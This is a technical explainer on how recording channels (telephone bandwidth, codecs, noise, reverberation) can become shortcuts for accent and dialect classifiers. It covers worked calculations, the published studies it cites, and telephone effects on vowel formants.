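# Channel and recording-quality shortcuts in accent and dialect recognition

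## How a recording is made and how a model labels its accent

Accent recognition is the automatic labelling of a recording by its speaker's accent, the pattern of pronunciation that goes with a region, social group or first language. Dialect recognition does the same for whole varieties of a language, which may also differ in words and grammar. *AccentCL* (Tseng, Quamer and colleagues, 2026) lists several uses, including analysing who speaks in a body of recordings and measuring whether other speech software works worse for some groups. To build such a system, someone gathers recordings, labels each one, and trains a model to reproduce the labels.

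A team might train a model to tell northern from southern speech in a country using studio recordings of northerners, who live near a university, and telephone recordings of southerners, who live far away. If the team trains the model on half of the speakers and it labels every recording from the other half correctly, it may have learned how the two groups pronounce their vowels, or it may equally have learned the difference between studio and telephone audio. *The Voice on the Line* (2026), which deals with callers' speech as automated phone agents receive it, describes a call as audio sampled 8,000 times a second and then converted to 16,000, with only a flat floor of noise above the speech band. A few lines of code that compared the energy above 4,000 hertz with the energy below it could separate north from south perfectly, even if everyone in the country had the same accent.

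The perfect score fits both explanations. This section explains how speech is recorded and how a classifier processes the recording, to show why a model might rely on the telephone's effects on the audio.

### From the mouth to the file

Engineers use "channel" to mean everything that changes the sound between the speaker's mouth and the stored file. This includes the room, the microphone, the transmission, the codec (software that compresses and decompresses sound) and any other processing. A recording's channel and background noise together make up its recording condition.

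The room changes the sound of a voice before it reaches the microphone. Outdoors, a microphone picks up mostly the direct sound. Indoors, it also picks up reverberation, which is sound reflected from the walls, the ceiling and the table. Each reflection arrives later and weaker than the direct sound because it has travelled further and lost energy at every surface. Sound travels about 343 metres a second at 20 °C, so a reflection with a path 3.4 metres longer than the direct one arrives about 10 milliseconds later. According to the textbook chapter *Environmental Robustness*, reverberation times of over 100 milliseconds are not uncommon in office rooms, and that is longer than many consonants last.

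The microphone then strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. This effect varies with the model of microphone and its distance from the mouth. A headset picks up little of the room but a lot of breath and lip smacking, and it can pop on a *p*. A microphone on a desk picks up more of the room and less of these mouth noises.

Noise from a fan, a slamming door or other people talking joins the speech at the same point. The usual measure of how much it matters is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which *Information Loss in the Human Auditory System* (2018) defines as the average power of the speech divided by the power of the noise. People mostly quote it in decibels, as 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power). At 20 decibels the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels the two are equal.

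A single equation covers the story so far:

y(t) = h(t) * x(t) + n(t)

Here x is the speech as it leaves the mouth, n is the noise, y is the recording, and h is the impulse response of the channel, roughly what the microphone would register if someone made one very short click where the speaker stands. The star stands for convolution. For sampled sound it means that each value of the recording is a weighted sum of the present and earlier values of the speech, with h supplying the weights:

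y[t] = Σₖ h[k] · x[t − k] + n[t]

A filter of this kind has two sorts of effect, which *Helsinki Speech Challenge 2024* (2024) calls frequency attenuation and temporal dispersion: it weakens some frequencies, and it smears sound over time. The first is easier to see after a change of viewpoint. If one cuts the recording into short slices and measures the strength of each frequency f in each slice k, convolution turns into multiplication, and *DeepFilterGAN* (2025), a paper on cleaning up speech, writes the same model as

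Y(k, f) = H(k, f) · X(k, f) + N(k, f)

Now suppose that the channel stays the same throughout the recording, that its echoes are short compared with a slice, and that the noise is weak. Taking logarithms gives

log |Y(k, f)|² ≈ log |X(k, f)|² + log |H(f)|²

The speech term changes from slice to slice as the speaker moves from one sound to the next. The channel term doesn't depend on k, so at a given frequency it adds the same amount to every slice that contains speech. During a pause, X drops to zero and only the noise remains, so the recording captures the surroundings without the voice.

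Several effects in real recordings do not fit the equation because they change loud sounds differently from soft ones, or speech differently from silence. The simplest is clipping, which happens when the speaker is too loud for the recorder's setting. A common audio format stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and any value outside that range is stored as the nearest limit. This flattens the peaks of the waves, and the resulting corners add frequencies that were not in the voice.

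Many phones and meeting programs next try to remove noise. The crudest method is the noise gate, which mutes the sound whenever its energy falls below a threshold. Aalto University's *Noise attenuation*, a chapter of an online textbook, demonstrates the cost: the gate typically swallows plosives (sounds such as *p* and *t*) at the beginnings of words. Keeping the gate open for a few hundred milliseconds after the last speech makes the result more natural. A subtler method, spectral subtraction, estimates the energy of the noise at each frequency, often from the pauses, and subtracts it everywhere:

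estimated speech energy = max(|Y|² − noise energy, 0)

The noise estimate is never exact. Where it is too high, the suppressor removes speech along with the noise, and processing individual frequencies can leave isolated specks of sound called musical noise. Aalto University's *Speech enhancement* says that processing that removes distortion almost always distorts the wanted speech as well. A suppressor therefore leaves its own traces, most obviously unnaturally quiet pauses.

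Transmission usually narrows the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the recording carries. Digital sound needs at least two samples for every cycle of a wave (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*), so a file with 8,000 samples a second can hold nothing above 4,000 hertz, and a file with 16,000 can hold nothing above 8,000. Traditional telephony carries less than that, about 300 to 3,400 hertz. Newer "wideband" telephony carries more. One codec standardised by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, carries 50 to 7,000 hertz in its wideband mode. Band-limiting is a filter and so belongs in h, but it is a severe one, since no later step can recover the frequencies it removes. Bandwidth extension programs fill the empty range with plausible content that they generate themselves.

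The sampling rate in a file's header sets only an upper limit on its bandwidth. Converting a telephone recording from 8,000 to 16,000 samples a second produces a file in the same format as the studio recording, but the upper half of its frequency range is empty or nearly empty. In *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*, Saijo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in public speech collections by resampling each file to the lowest rate that covered the frequencies it contained.

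Last comes the codec, usually a lossy one, meaning that it throws information away for good. The standard telephone codec, G.711, squeezes 16-bit samples into 8 bits on a logarithmic scale, as *Multilingual Voicemail and Answering Machine Detection via Pretrained Audio Embeddings* (2026) describes. In the variant called mu-law, a sample x between −1 and 1 becomes

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(1 + 255|x|) / log(256)

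Mu-law maps a sample at 1% of full volume to about 23% of the output range. Quiet sounds therefore get finer steps than loud ones, which suits the ear. North America and Japan use mu-law, and most other countries use a slightly different curve, A-law, so the codec can vary with the country. Although G.711 is old, its two variants still account for more than 99% of the traditional telephone traffic that passes through the operator Infobip, according to *On the Language and Gender Biases* (2025).

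Internet calls use more flexible codecs, such as Opus. *RTP Payload Format for the Opus Speech and Audio Codec* (Spittka, Vos and Valin, 2015) describes how to send Opus audio over networks. The codec runs at 6 to 510 kilobits a second and has five bandwidths, from 4,000 to 20,000 hertz. To save data, it can stop transmitting when the speaker falls silent. The receiving end then fills the gap with generated "comfort noise", so the pause contains no sound from the caller's room. Networks also lose packets of data. Websites may compress an upload a second time, so a file from the internet can show the effects of several codecs.

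### Accent and dialect

The cues the model should pick up are small by comparison. In most American accents the *t* in *lotus* is a tap, a single quick touch of the tongue behind the teeth, while many British speakers say a full *t*. This is a phonetic cue, which belongs to accent. Dialects can also differ in the words themselves, and a written transcript would preserve these lexical cues. For example, an Egyptian asking "what?" says *ēh*, and a Syrian or Lebanese speaker says *shū*. In *ADI-20*, Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2025) treat accent as one component of dialect, alongside vocabulary and grammar, and stress that the Arabic dialects differ in all three.

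Both kinds of cue appear only when the speaker happens to use the right sound or word. A ten-second recording may contain one tapped *t* lasting a few hundredths of a second, or none, whereas the microphone and the line affect all ten seconds.

### From the file to a label

A classifier first converts the waveform into a form that is easier to compare. Traditionally, it splits the recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, each starting 10 milliseconds after the last. A Fourier transform measures the energy at each frequency in each window. Together, these measurements form a spectrogram, which plots the energy by time and frequency. Most systems then merge the frequencies into 80 or 128 bands and take the logarithm of the energy in each. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.

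Older systems also compute cepstral coefficients by applying another Fourier-type transform to the logarithmic spectrum. The first dozen coefficients describe the spectrum's broad shape, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips, and leave out the fine ripple that comes from the pitch of the voice. The broad shape also depends on the microphone. *Environmental Robustness* shows that, when there is little noise, the cepstrum of a recording is the cepstrum of the speech plus a fixed vector for the channel.

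Newer systems replace hand-designed features with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces after training on thousands of hours of speech. OpenAI trained the speech recogniser Whisper, for example, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Its first half, the encoder, converts sound into a sequence of embeddings, and developers can attach a classifier to the encoder. The numbers have no ready interpretation, and *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets* (2025) points out that designers of these systems do not usually aim for one. Nobody can therefore look up whether a given number varies with the vowel or with the telephone line.

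AccentCL, by Tseng and colleagues, is a good example of current design. It passes the recording through a Whisper encoder whose weights stay fixed during training. It reduces the output of four intermediate layers to 256 numbers each per time step and joins them into one list of 1,024. It then pools over time by computing the average and standard deviation of each number across the recording, counting more heavily the time steps that a trained component rates as informative. A small network compresses the result into one accent embedding, and a final linear layer converts the embedding into a score for each of five regional accents. Elleuch and colleagues build a similar Whisper-based classifier for Arabic dialects and compare it with ECAPA-TDNN, a network that takes mel bands as input and was first trained to tell speakers apart.

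Pooling deserves a closer look, because a classifier needs one answer per recording and has to summarise somehow. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives the reasoning for a plain average: it should cancel out local phonetic information and amplify whatever belongs to the utterance as a whole. A speaker's general vocal habits belong to the utterance as a whole, and so does the channel. Averaging the logarithmic equation over K slices of speech makes the point:

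average of log |Y(k, f)|² ≈ average of log |X(k, f)|² + log |H(f)|²

Averaging over time blurs the vowels and consonants into an average spectrum but leaves the channel term unchanged. Adding the standard deviation does not remove the problem, because steady noise fills in the quiet moments and makes the energy in each band vary less than in a clean recording. Weighted pooling could in principle concentrate on the moment of the tapped *t*, but only if doing so reduces the training loss.

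Training works on the final scores. The model converts its scores a₁, …, a_C for the C accents into probabilities,

p(c) = exp(a_c) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p(correct label), averaged over the training recordings. This formula contains the recording's label and the model's probabilities, and nothing else. A model that puts 99% on "south" because of a vowel has a loss of about 0.01 on that recording. A model that puts 99% on "south" because of the empty band above 4,000 hertz has exactly the same loss. Training rewards any cue that predicts the label, and the most convenient cue is one that is present in every recording and easy to compute.

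The formula also implies that training pushes up the correct label's score in proportion to 1 − p(correct label). Once the telephone cue has brought that probability to 99%, the push is a hundredth of its full size, so training does little to make the model learn the vowels as well.

### Scores and splits

Accuracy is the share of test recordings that the model labels correctly. It misleads when the classes differ in size. With 900 northern and 100 southern recordings, a model that always answers "north" has an accuracy of 90%. Unweighted average recall (UAR) corrects for this. Recall is the share of one class's recordings that the model labels correctly, and UAR is the plain average over the classes:

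UAR = (1/C) Σ_c (correct in class c / recordings in class c)

The same model has a recall of 100% for the north and 0% for the south, so its UAR is 50%. Some researchers, including Tseng and colleagues, call this measure balanced accuracy. Chance level is the score expected without any information from the audio. For UAR with C accents, it is 1/C, so 50% for two accents and 20% for five. For accuracy, the sensible comparison is the share of the largest class, here 90%.

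Equal error rate (EER) suits a yes-or-no question such as "is this Egyptian Arabic?". The system scores each recording and accepts those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. At an EER of 10%, the system rejects 10% of the Egyptian recordings and accepts 10% of the others. A lower EER is better, and guessing gives 50%.

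All these numbers depend on which recordings go into the test. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (He and Beigi, 2026) describes two ways to split L2-ARCTIC, a collection of non-native English with 24 speakers, four for each of six first languages. A file-level split shuffles the 26,867 recordings and sets some aside for testing, so nearly every test speaker also occurs in training. The model can then identify the speaker and give the label it learned for that speaker. In a speaker-disjoint split, no speaker occurs in both training and test. He and Beigi use four rounds, each testing on one speaker per first language and training on the other three. Each round has several thousand test recordings but only six test speakers, so one unusual speaker can change the score considerably.

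The team that used studio and telephone recordings had a speaker-disjoint split, and none of the southerners in its test set appeared in its training data. But they had all phoned in, so the model could reach 100% accuracy and UAR and an EER of zero without learning anything about southern vowels.

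## When a property of the recording becomes a shortcut

Machine-learning researchers call a rule such as "telephone means south" a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applied this name to failures that others had studied as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was picking up cues from the questioner's face. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails on systematically different data, where the intended rule still works.

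Their simplest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that the researchers wanted it to use shape.

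### Three conditions

In accent and dialect recognition, a recording condition becomes a shortcut when three things hold:

1. In the training data, the recording condition is associated with the dialect label.
2. The model uses the recording condition to choose a label.
3. Where people deploy the model, the association is absent, much weaker or reversed.

Write D for the dialect and R for the recording condition. The first condition is then a fact about the data:

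P_train(R | D = north) ≠ P_train(R | D = south)

The second is a fact about the model:

P(output | do(R = telephone)) ≠ P(output | do(R = studio))

The "do" comes from causal inference and means setting R while leaving everything else unchanged, for example by sending the same studio sentence through a telephone codec. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define use this way in an audit of a benchmark for judging the intentions of drones from video. For speech, a change in output is not enough to show a shortcut, because a telephone line also removes parts of consonants and can therefore change the output of a model that has learned only pronunciation. The sign of a shortcut is that the model's output for the northerner's sentence moves towards "south", the label that came with telephones in training.

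The third condition, failure on new data, is open to dispute. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut in fake-speech detectors by two conditions that resemble the first two here, and treats failure on new data as a symptom. Geirhos and colleagues make that failure part of the definition. If it is included, nobody can identify a shortcut from the model and its training data alone; they also need to know where the model will be used. But without it, "shortcut" would cover every use of a cue that the designers didn't have in mind, including harmless ones.

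Several properties of a recording can become shortcuts. *SEAM* (2026), which deals with telling scripted from spontaneous speech in interviews, lists microphones, rooms, loudness, codec traces and long stretches without speech as "channel shortcuts".

### New speakers with the same equipment

A speaker-disjoint split puts new speakers in the test set but leaves P(R | D) unchanged, so the rule "telephone means south" still works there. Testing on 10,000 new speakers instead of ten makes the score more precise, but no better as a measure of whether the model uses vowels.

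Geirhos and colleagues describe a close parallel in medicine. A model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Splitting the data by patient would not have exposed the problem, because new patients at the same hospital are X-rayed with the same token.

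An obvious remedy is to split the data by equipment as well, so that the test set contains microphones and lines absent from the training data. This requires recordings of each dialect from more than one set-up. If each dialect was recorded on its own single set-up, grouping the recordings by dialect gives the same groups as grouping them by channel, and no split can show whether the model recognises the dialect or the channel.

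### A calculation with two cues

A small model shows how much damage a channel shortcut can do. Suppose two dialects are equally common, and let D be +1 for north and −1 for south. Each recording has two numerical cues. The linguistic cue L, perhaps an average vowel measurement, has a mean of 0.5 for northerners and −0.5 for southerners. The channel cue R, perhaps the energy above 4,000 hertz, has means of 1.5 and −1.5. Within each dialect, both cues have a variance of 1 and are independent of each other.

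A linear classifier multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and answers "north" if the sum is positive. Because the variances are equal and the cues independent, the best weights are proportional to the distances between the dialects' means:

S = 0.5 L + 1.5 R

For a northern recording, S has a mean of 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.5. Its variance is 0.5² + 1.5², which is also 2.5, so its standard deviation is about 1.58. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The chance that S is positive, and the answer correct, is

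Φ(2.5 / 1.58) = Φ(1.58) ≈ 94%

The southern case is symmetric, so in-domain accuracy is 94%. A classifier that used only the linguistic cue would score Φ(0.5), or 69%, and one that used only the channel would score Φ(1.5), or 93%. Adding pronunciation to the channel cue therefore raises accuracy by about one percentage point.

Now swap the channels, so that northerners phone in and southerners visit the studio. The channel's contribution changes sign, and the mean of S for a northerner becomes 0.25 − 2.25 = −2. The spread stays the same:

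Φ(−2 / 1.58) = Φ(−1.26) ≈ 10%

The classifier is now wrong nine times out of ten. If instead the channel is unrelated to dialect, half the recordings follow the old pattern and half the swapped one, so the accuracy is (94.3% + 10.3%) / 2, or about 52%. Recording everyone in the studio gives the same average, but recall is 94% for northerners and only 10% for southerners, most of whom the classifier labels as northern.

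The linguistic cue never changes, so a classifier that used it alone would have scored 69% every time. Training on the original data would not produce that classifier, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the log-odds of "north" equal L + 3R. A recording with a fairly northern vowel (L = 1) and a fairly telephone-like spectrum (R = −1) then has log-odds of −2, or a 12% probability of being northern.

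*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses the same model with arbitrary means. It considers recordings that follow the training pattern and recordings that break it as two groups, and asks which single linear classifier has the best accuracy on whichever group it handles worse. For weights w_L and w_R, the accuracies in the present example are

Φ((0.5 w_L ± 1.5 w_R) / √(w_L² + w_R²))

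with a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other. Any weight on the channel, positive or negative, helps one group and hurts the other, so the best worst case has w_R = 0. The price is 25 points of in-domain accuracy. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) notes the general form of this trade: when the proper cues are noisy, even an ideal model needs the spurious one to reach its best average score.

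A larger model does not necessarily help either. In simulations with noisy core and spurious features, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that increasing the model's size lowered average test error but raised error in the worst-performing group. Removing the spurious feature eliminated this harm.

### Present, sufficient and used

People who suspect a channel shortcut often have evidence only that the channel cue is present or sufficient, not that the model uses it. A cue is present if one can recover it from the recording or the model's embedding, sufficient if a classifier given only that cue can label the dialects well, and used if changing it changes the model's answer. In the calculation, the channel cue is present and sufficient even when the classifier has w_R = 0 and therefore ignores it.

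Researchers usually test whether a model's embeddings contain a property by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from them. *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations* (2026) used probes to test for the reverberation time, volume and shape of rooms. Models that had learned from unlabelled audio tended to retain this information, while models trained to locate sound sources retained little of it, so whether embeddings contain a property depends partly on how the model was trained.

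A probe can detect a property in an embedding even if the classifier doesn't use that property, as Su and Zhang prove with a short example. Their embedding consists of two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and the classifier's output depends only on the sign of Z. A probe can recover M perfectly, but changing M never alters the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in BERT, a language model, when they removed properties such as part of speech from its internal representations and measured the effect on word prediction. How well a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much its removal affected prediction.

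A probe's failure to find a property is also weak evidence that the property is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Transplanting some middle-layer activations from one image to another flipped the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. Small samples make weak correlations harder to detect. Su and Zhang calculated that their probe could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the 0.08 they observed ruled out very little. Accent collections with a handful of speakers per class have the same limitation.

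Showing that a recording property is sufficient to predict the label is stronger evidence. If a classifier can identify an Arabic dialect from silence alone, the recordings contain easy cues to the label that are unrelated to pronunciation, and a high score on them no longer shows that a model recognises dialect. A model that also receives the speech may not use those cues, however. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports such a case. The experimenters trained classifiers on target sounds paired with an added sound, such as birds with wind or cars with a male voice. When the added sound was present at test time, four of the five target classes had higher recall than with a classifier trained on clean sounds, as expected from a shortcut. Recall was not higher for dogs, which were paired with ticking clocks, so there was no sign that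 the classifier had benefited from the clock.

### Mismatch, noise and other shortcuts

Channel mismatch is a difference in recording conditions between training and test data. A model trained on studio recordings of both dialects and then used on telephone calls has a mismatch but no shortcut, because the studio conditions didn't predict the label. A shortcut can also exist without a visible mismatch, as in the team's speaker-disjoint test.

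Rubio and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a shortcut from that of plain mismatch between training and test recordings. Their detectors distinguish human speech from synthetic speech, and in their 2019 training collection the two kinds differed in how much silence surrounded the words. They compared a detector trained with added noise and distortion against one whose more varied training also included trimming the silence. When they put four seconds of noise in front of the synthetic test recordings, leaving the speech unchanged, the first detector's weighted error count rose to about 67 times its original value, while the second's rose by 42%. On recordings that had passed through GSM, a mobile telephone codec, the counts rose by 81% and 68%. They attribute the large difference between the detectors in the noise test to a shortcut, and the similar losses under GSM to mismatch.

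The factor of 67 can mislead because the first detector's cost started at only 0.004. It rose to roughly 0.27, while the second detector's rose from 0.20 to 0.29. The first clearly depended more on the silence, but after the change the two were about equally bad. GSM was classified as mere mismatch because, in that dataset, the codec was unrelated to whether the speech was synthetic. In a dataset where only southerners called over GSM, the same codec would satisfy the first condition for a shortcut.

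Noise ordinarily lowers accuracy by hiding the linguistic cue. In the two-cue model, doubling the standard deviation of L reduces the linguistic classifier's accuracy from 69% to Φ(0.25), or 60%, and more noise brings it closer to 50% but not below. An accuracy of 10% requires a cue that points firmly to the wrong answer. In practice a shortcut is rarely this obvious, because deployment seldom reverses the training pattern exactly. A more realistic sign is that errors consistently favour the dialect whose training recordings were made on similar equipment.

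Accent models can pick up other shortcuts too. A model may memorise individual voices, which a speaker-disjoint split exposes. It may also learn topics. If the southern interviews were about fishing, the model could treat the word "boat" as evidence of a southern accent. Re-recording the same interviews would not remove this cue, because it is in the words themselves. Having everyone read the same text would remove it, but the channel shortcut would remain if the accent groups were recorded on different microphones.

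### Planted backgrounds in SpurAudio

To observe all three conditions at once, an experimenter must control which background goes with which label. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) did this for everyday sounds. It mixed foreground sounds, such as coughing, with unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner, set 8 decibels lower. Two annotators paired every foreground class with four background classes. After quality checks, 16,378 of the 50,116 mixtures remained.

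The task is few-shot classification, in which a model receives one or five labelled examples of each class and then labels new recordings. In matched tests, the new recordings of a class had the same kinds of background as its examples. In broken tests, they had backgrounds that also occurred with other classes. One standard method assigns a recording to the class whose examples have the nearest average embedding. With a small network and five examples per class, its accuracy was 71.9% in matched tests and 61.2% in broken ones. With one example per class, the figures were 52.1% and 49.8%, so additional examples made the model more accurate but also more dependent on the background. The gap between matched and broken tests grew when the backgrounds were louder, or when every class's backgrounds appeared with all the other classes.

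A third test indicates that the matching background had been providing clues to the correct answer, so the ten-point drop was not simply due to unfamiliar backgrounds being distracting. Abu Ayoub and colleagues also presented the new sounds with no background, which should be the easiest condition if backgrounds only distract. Accuracy was higher than in the broken tests but still lower than in the matched ones.

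Large pretrained models were also affected. With embeddings from Qwen2-Audio, which has 7 billion parameters, the nearest-average method fell from 94.7% to 85.0%. A method that labels all the new recordings jointly lost only 1.5 points on the same embeddings. The proposed explanation is that a change of background mostly alters an embedding's length, not its direction, which causes errors in methods that measure plain distance.

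SpurAudio tests added sounds, the n in the recording equation, but not microphones or codecs, which alter the speech itself. Its classes are also much easier to distinguish than neighbouring accents, which may partly explain why its losses are much milder than those in the two-cue calculation, where the proper cue is weak.

### Cases that strain the definition

Sometimes the model is supposed to recognise the channel. The frequency of mains electricity fluctuates around 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in the United States and Canada, and microphones near electrical equipment can pick up the hum. *InterGridNet* (Korgialas, Tsingalis and colleagues, 2025) uses the mains signal to identify which of nine power grids a recording came from, with 92% accuracy on 100 test recordings. Sixty of these came straight from the mains and the rest from microphones beside large electrical devices, so the result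 is weak evidence about ordinary speech. *VoIPLoc* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2021) infers an internet caller's location from the echoes of the room. Neither system is taking a shortcut, because its task is to locate the recording. The same hum would be a shortcut in a model meant to tell American from British English, and that model would fail for an American phoning from London.

Accent is the target in accent recognition, but it can become a shortcut in language identification. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) examined a language identification model that recognised 14% of the non-native English clips in one collection as English, 57% in a second and 93% in a third. When it was wrong, it mostly answered with the speaker's first language or a related one. The paper links the differences between collections to accent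 strength, which it estimates from how low a probability Whisper assigns to the words. A poor recording could also lower that probability, so some of the difference may come from the channel.

A harder case is a region where most calls really do have poor audio. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls this kind of correlation between region and audio quality world-induced. Sampling-induced correlations, by contrast, come from how a team collects its data. A world-induced correlation may last for years. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night, even though neither causes the other.

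If 90% of calls follow the training pattern, the two-cue classifier's accuracy is 0.9 × 94.3% + 0.1 × 10.3%, or about 86%, compared with 69% for pronunciation alone. It remains more accurate until the share of calls that follow the pattern falls to 70%. Judged by average accuracy, the association does not fail and the third condition is not met. But the classifier still labels southerners with excellent lines correctly only 10% of the time, and an upgrade to the southern network would give most southerners excellent lines.

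Bell and Wang found that researchers call a correlation spurious for several reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, does not generalise, is not what a person would use, or does harm. A company that only wants to route calls to the nearest office could reasonably use the bad line as a clue, but the line is irrelevant to accent recognition, however reliably it predicts the region. It seems best to apply the third condition to groups of callers as well as to the average, and to call a cue a shortcut if it is misleading for any identifiable group.

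Finally, the surroundings can change the speech itself. People unconsciously adjust their voices in noise to remain intelligible, a response called the Lombard effect. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Mandarin Lombard Flavor Classification*, found four distinct categories of such speech as background noise rose from 30 to 80 decibels. *EMALG* (2023), which presents a collection of 10,200 Mandarin sentences from 34 speakers, reports longer vowels, relatively more energy at high frequencies and, among women, a higher first formant (the lowest resonance of the vocal tract). Vowel length and formants also help distinguish accents. The adjustments differed between Mandarin and English speakers, so a correction developed for one language may not suit another.

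If a team records one dialect in noisy markets and another in quiet homes, a model could learn to treat the way people speak in markets as an accent. By the three conditions this is a shortcut, since the association comes from the recording sites and would disappear if the speakers changed places. But it isn't strictly a channel effect, and measurements of the file may not show which kind of effect is present. *XPPG-PCA* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in rating the severity of speech disorders. Estimates of signal-to-noise ratio track severity, partly because disordered speech distributes its energy differently, but they may also reflect where the patients were recorded.

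Removing the market noise, or passing the quiet recordings through the same microphone and codec, would not change the lengthened vowels. Testing whether a model relies on them would require recording the same speakers in both the market and the quiet setting.

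## How telephones, codecs and noise alter the sounds that mark an accent

A channel can cause accent errors in two ways. The shortcuts described so far rely on a signature, such as an empty band above 4,000 hertz, that identifies the collection a file came from. But a telephone line also changes the vowels and consonants, so a vowel from one accent can end up with the same measurements as a vowel from another. A model that learned only pronunciation, from studio recordings of both accents, may then mislabel the speaker.

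The routes can also combine. If all the southern speakers in a training set were recorded by telephone, and the line raised one of their vowel measurements, a model could learn the raised value as a feature of southern pronunciation. The model would seem to be using accent, and filling the empty frequency band or trimming the pauses would not reveal the error.

### Close vowels and the bottom of the telephone band

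Phoneticians describe a vowel mainly by its formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. The first formant, F1, rises as the mouth opens, so it is low for close vowels such as *ee* and *oo* and high for *ah*. The second, F2, is high when the tongue is forward and low when it is back. Many differences between English accents show up in F1 and F2.

A voice has most of its energy at multiples of its pitch, called harmonics, and software estimates each formant from the harmonics around it. Traditional telephony weakens sounds below about 300 hertz, where close vowels have their F1. Künzel (2001), in *Beware of the 'telephone effect'*, explains that when the line weakens the lower part of the formant, the upper part counts for more and the estimate rises.

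Take a man with a pitch of 120 hertz whose *ee* has energies of 10, 8 and 2 at 240, 360 and 480 hertz. The average frequency, weighted by energy, is

(240 × 10 + 360 × 8 + 480 × 2) / 20 = 312 hertz

If the line cuts the lowest of these harmonics to a quarter of its energy, the average becomes

(240 × 2.5 + 360 × 8 + 480 × 2) / 12.5 ≈ 355 hertz

The speaker has not changed his pronunciation. Real formant software fits a model of the resonances instead of taking an average, but the missing energy shifts its estimate in the same direction.

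Künzel compared direct and landline recordings of ten men and ten women. F1 was higher in the landline recordings for every vowel tested except /a/, whose F1 is too high for the telephone's filter to affect. *Large-Scale Analysis of Formant Frequency Estimation Variability in Conversational Telephone Speech* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2009) gives the average rise as 5%. *Acoustic and perceptual effects of telephone transmission on vowel quality* (Lawrence, Nolan and McDougall, 2008) confirmed a shift in the close vowels of Standard Southern British English.

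Mobile phones seemed much worse. Byrne and Foulkes (2004), in *The 'Mobile Phone Effect' on vowel formants*, had six men and six women read a short passage into a mobile phone while a microphone in front of them recorded them directly. They measured 15 to 25 stressed vowels per speaker. On average, F1 was 29% higher at the far end of the call than in the direct recording, while F2 barely changed.

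A much larger experiment did not reproduce this result. Kinoshita and Osanai (2022), in *Effects of mobile phone transmission on formant measurements*, used simultaneous microphone and mobile recordings of 306 Japanese men reading syllables. Mean F1 changed by between −3.6% and +0.9%, depending on the vowel. The largest percentage fall was in /i/, a close vowel whose F1 should have risen. But individual speakers' F1 shifted considerably in both directions, and a statistical model fitted better when the phone's effect could vary by speaker.

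The two experiments differed in language, handset, network and speaking task, so it is hard to say which figure is more typical. The measurement method may matter too, since Kinoshita and Osanai's program chose the candidate peaks closest to each vowel's typical formants, which may have removed some gross errors. Jovicic, Jovanović and colleagues found that different ways of speaking into a mobile could displace F1 by up to 30% and F2 by nearly 15%. Subtracting a constant therefore cannot safely correct for the effect of mobile phones.

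Chen and colleagues compared the effects of telephone type and region on vowels in over 1,200 hours of conversation from 3,673 native speakers of American English. They balanced the samples so that each region contributed the same number of vowels from mobile and landline calls. F1 was higher on mobiles for all eight vowels, in both men and women. Region had a less regular effect on F1 in this collection. The team compared seven northern states with the rest of the country, looking for the Northern Cities Shift, a chain of vowel changes around the Great Lakes. Northern women had a higher and more fronted vowel in *trap*, as expected, but the vowel in *thought* differed in the opposite direction to the shift for both sexes. State borders only roughly match dialect boundaries, and the mobile and landline samples contained different utterances, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect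 of either region or phone type.

### A formant shift beside an accent difference

Whether a shift misleads depends on how far apart the accents are. The vowel in *kit* is a good test because its F1 lies near the bottom of the telephone band. In 1997, David Deterding reported an average F1 of 367 hertz for this vowel among male BBC broadcasters. In 1995, James Hillenbrand and colleagues had reported 427 hertz among men mostly from Michigan. The broadcasters spoke in full sentences and the Americans read single words, so part of the 60-hertz difference may come from the task.

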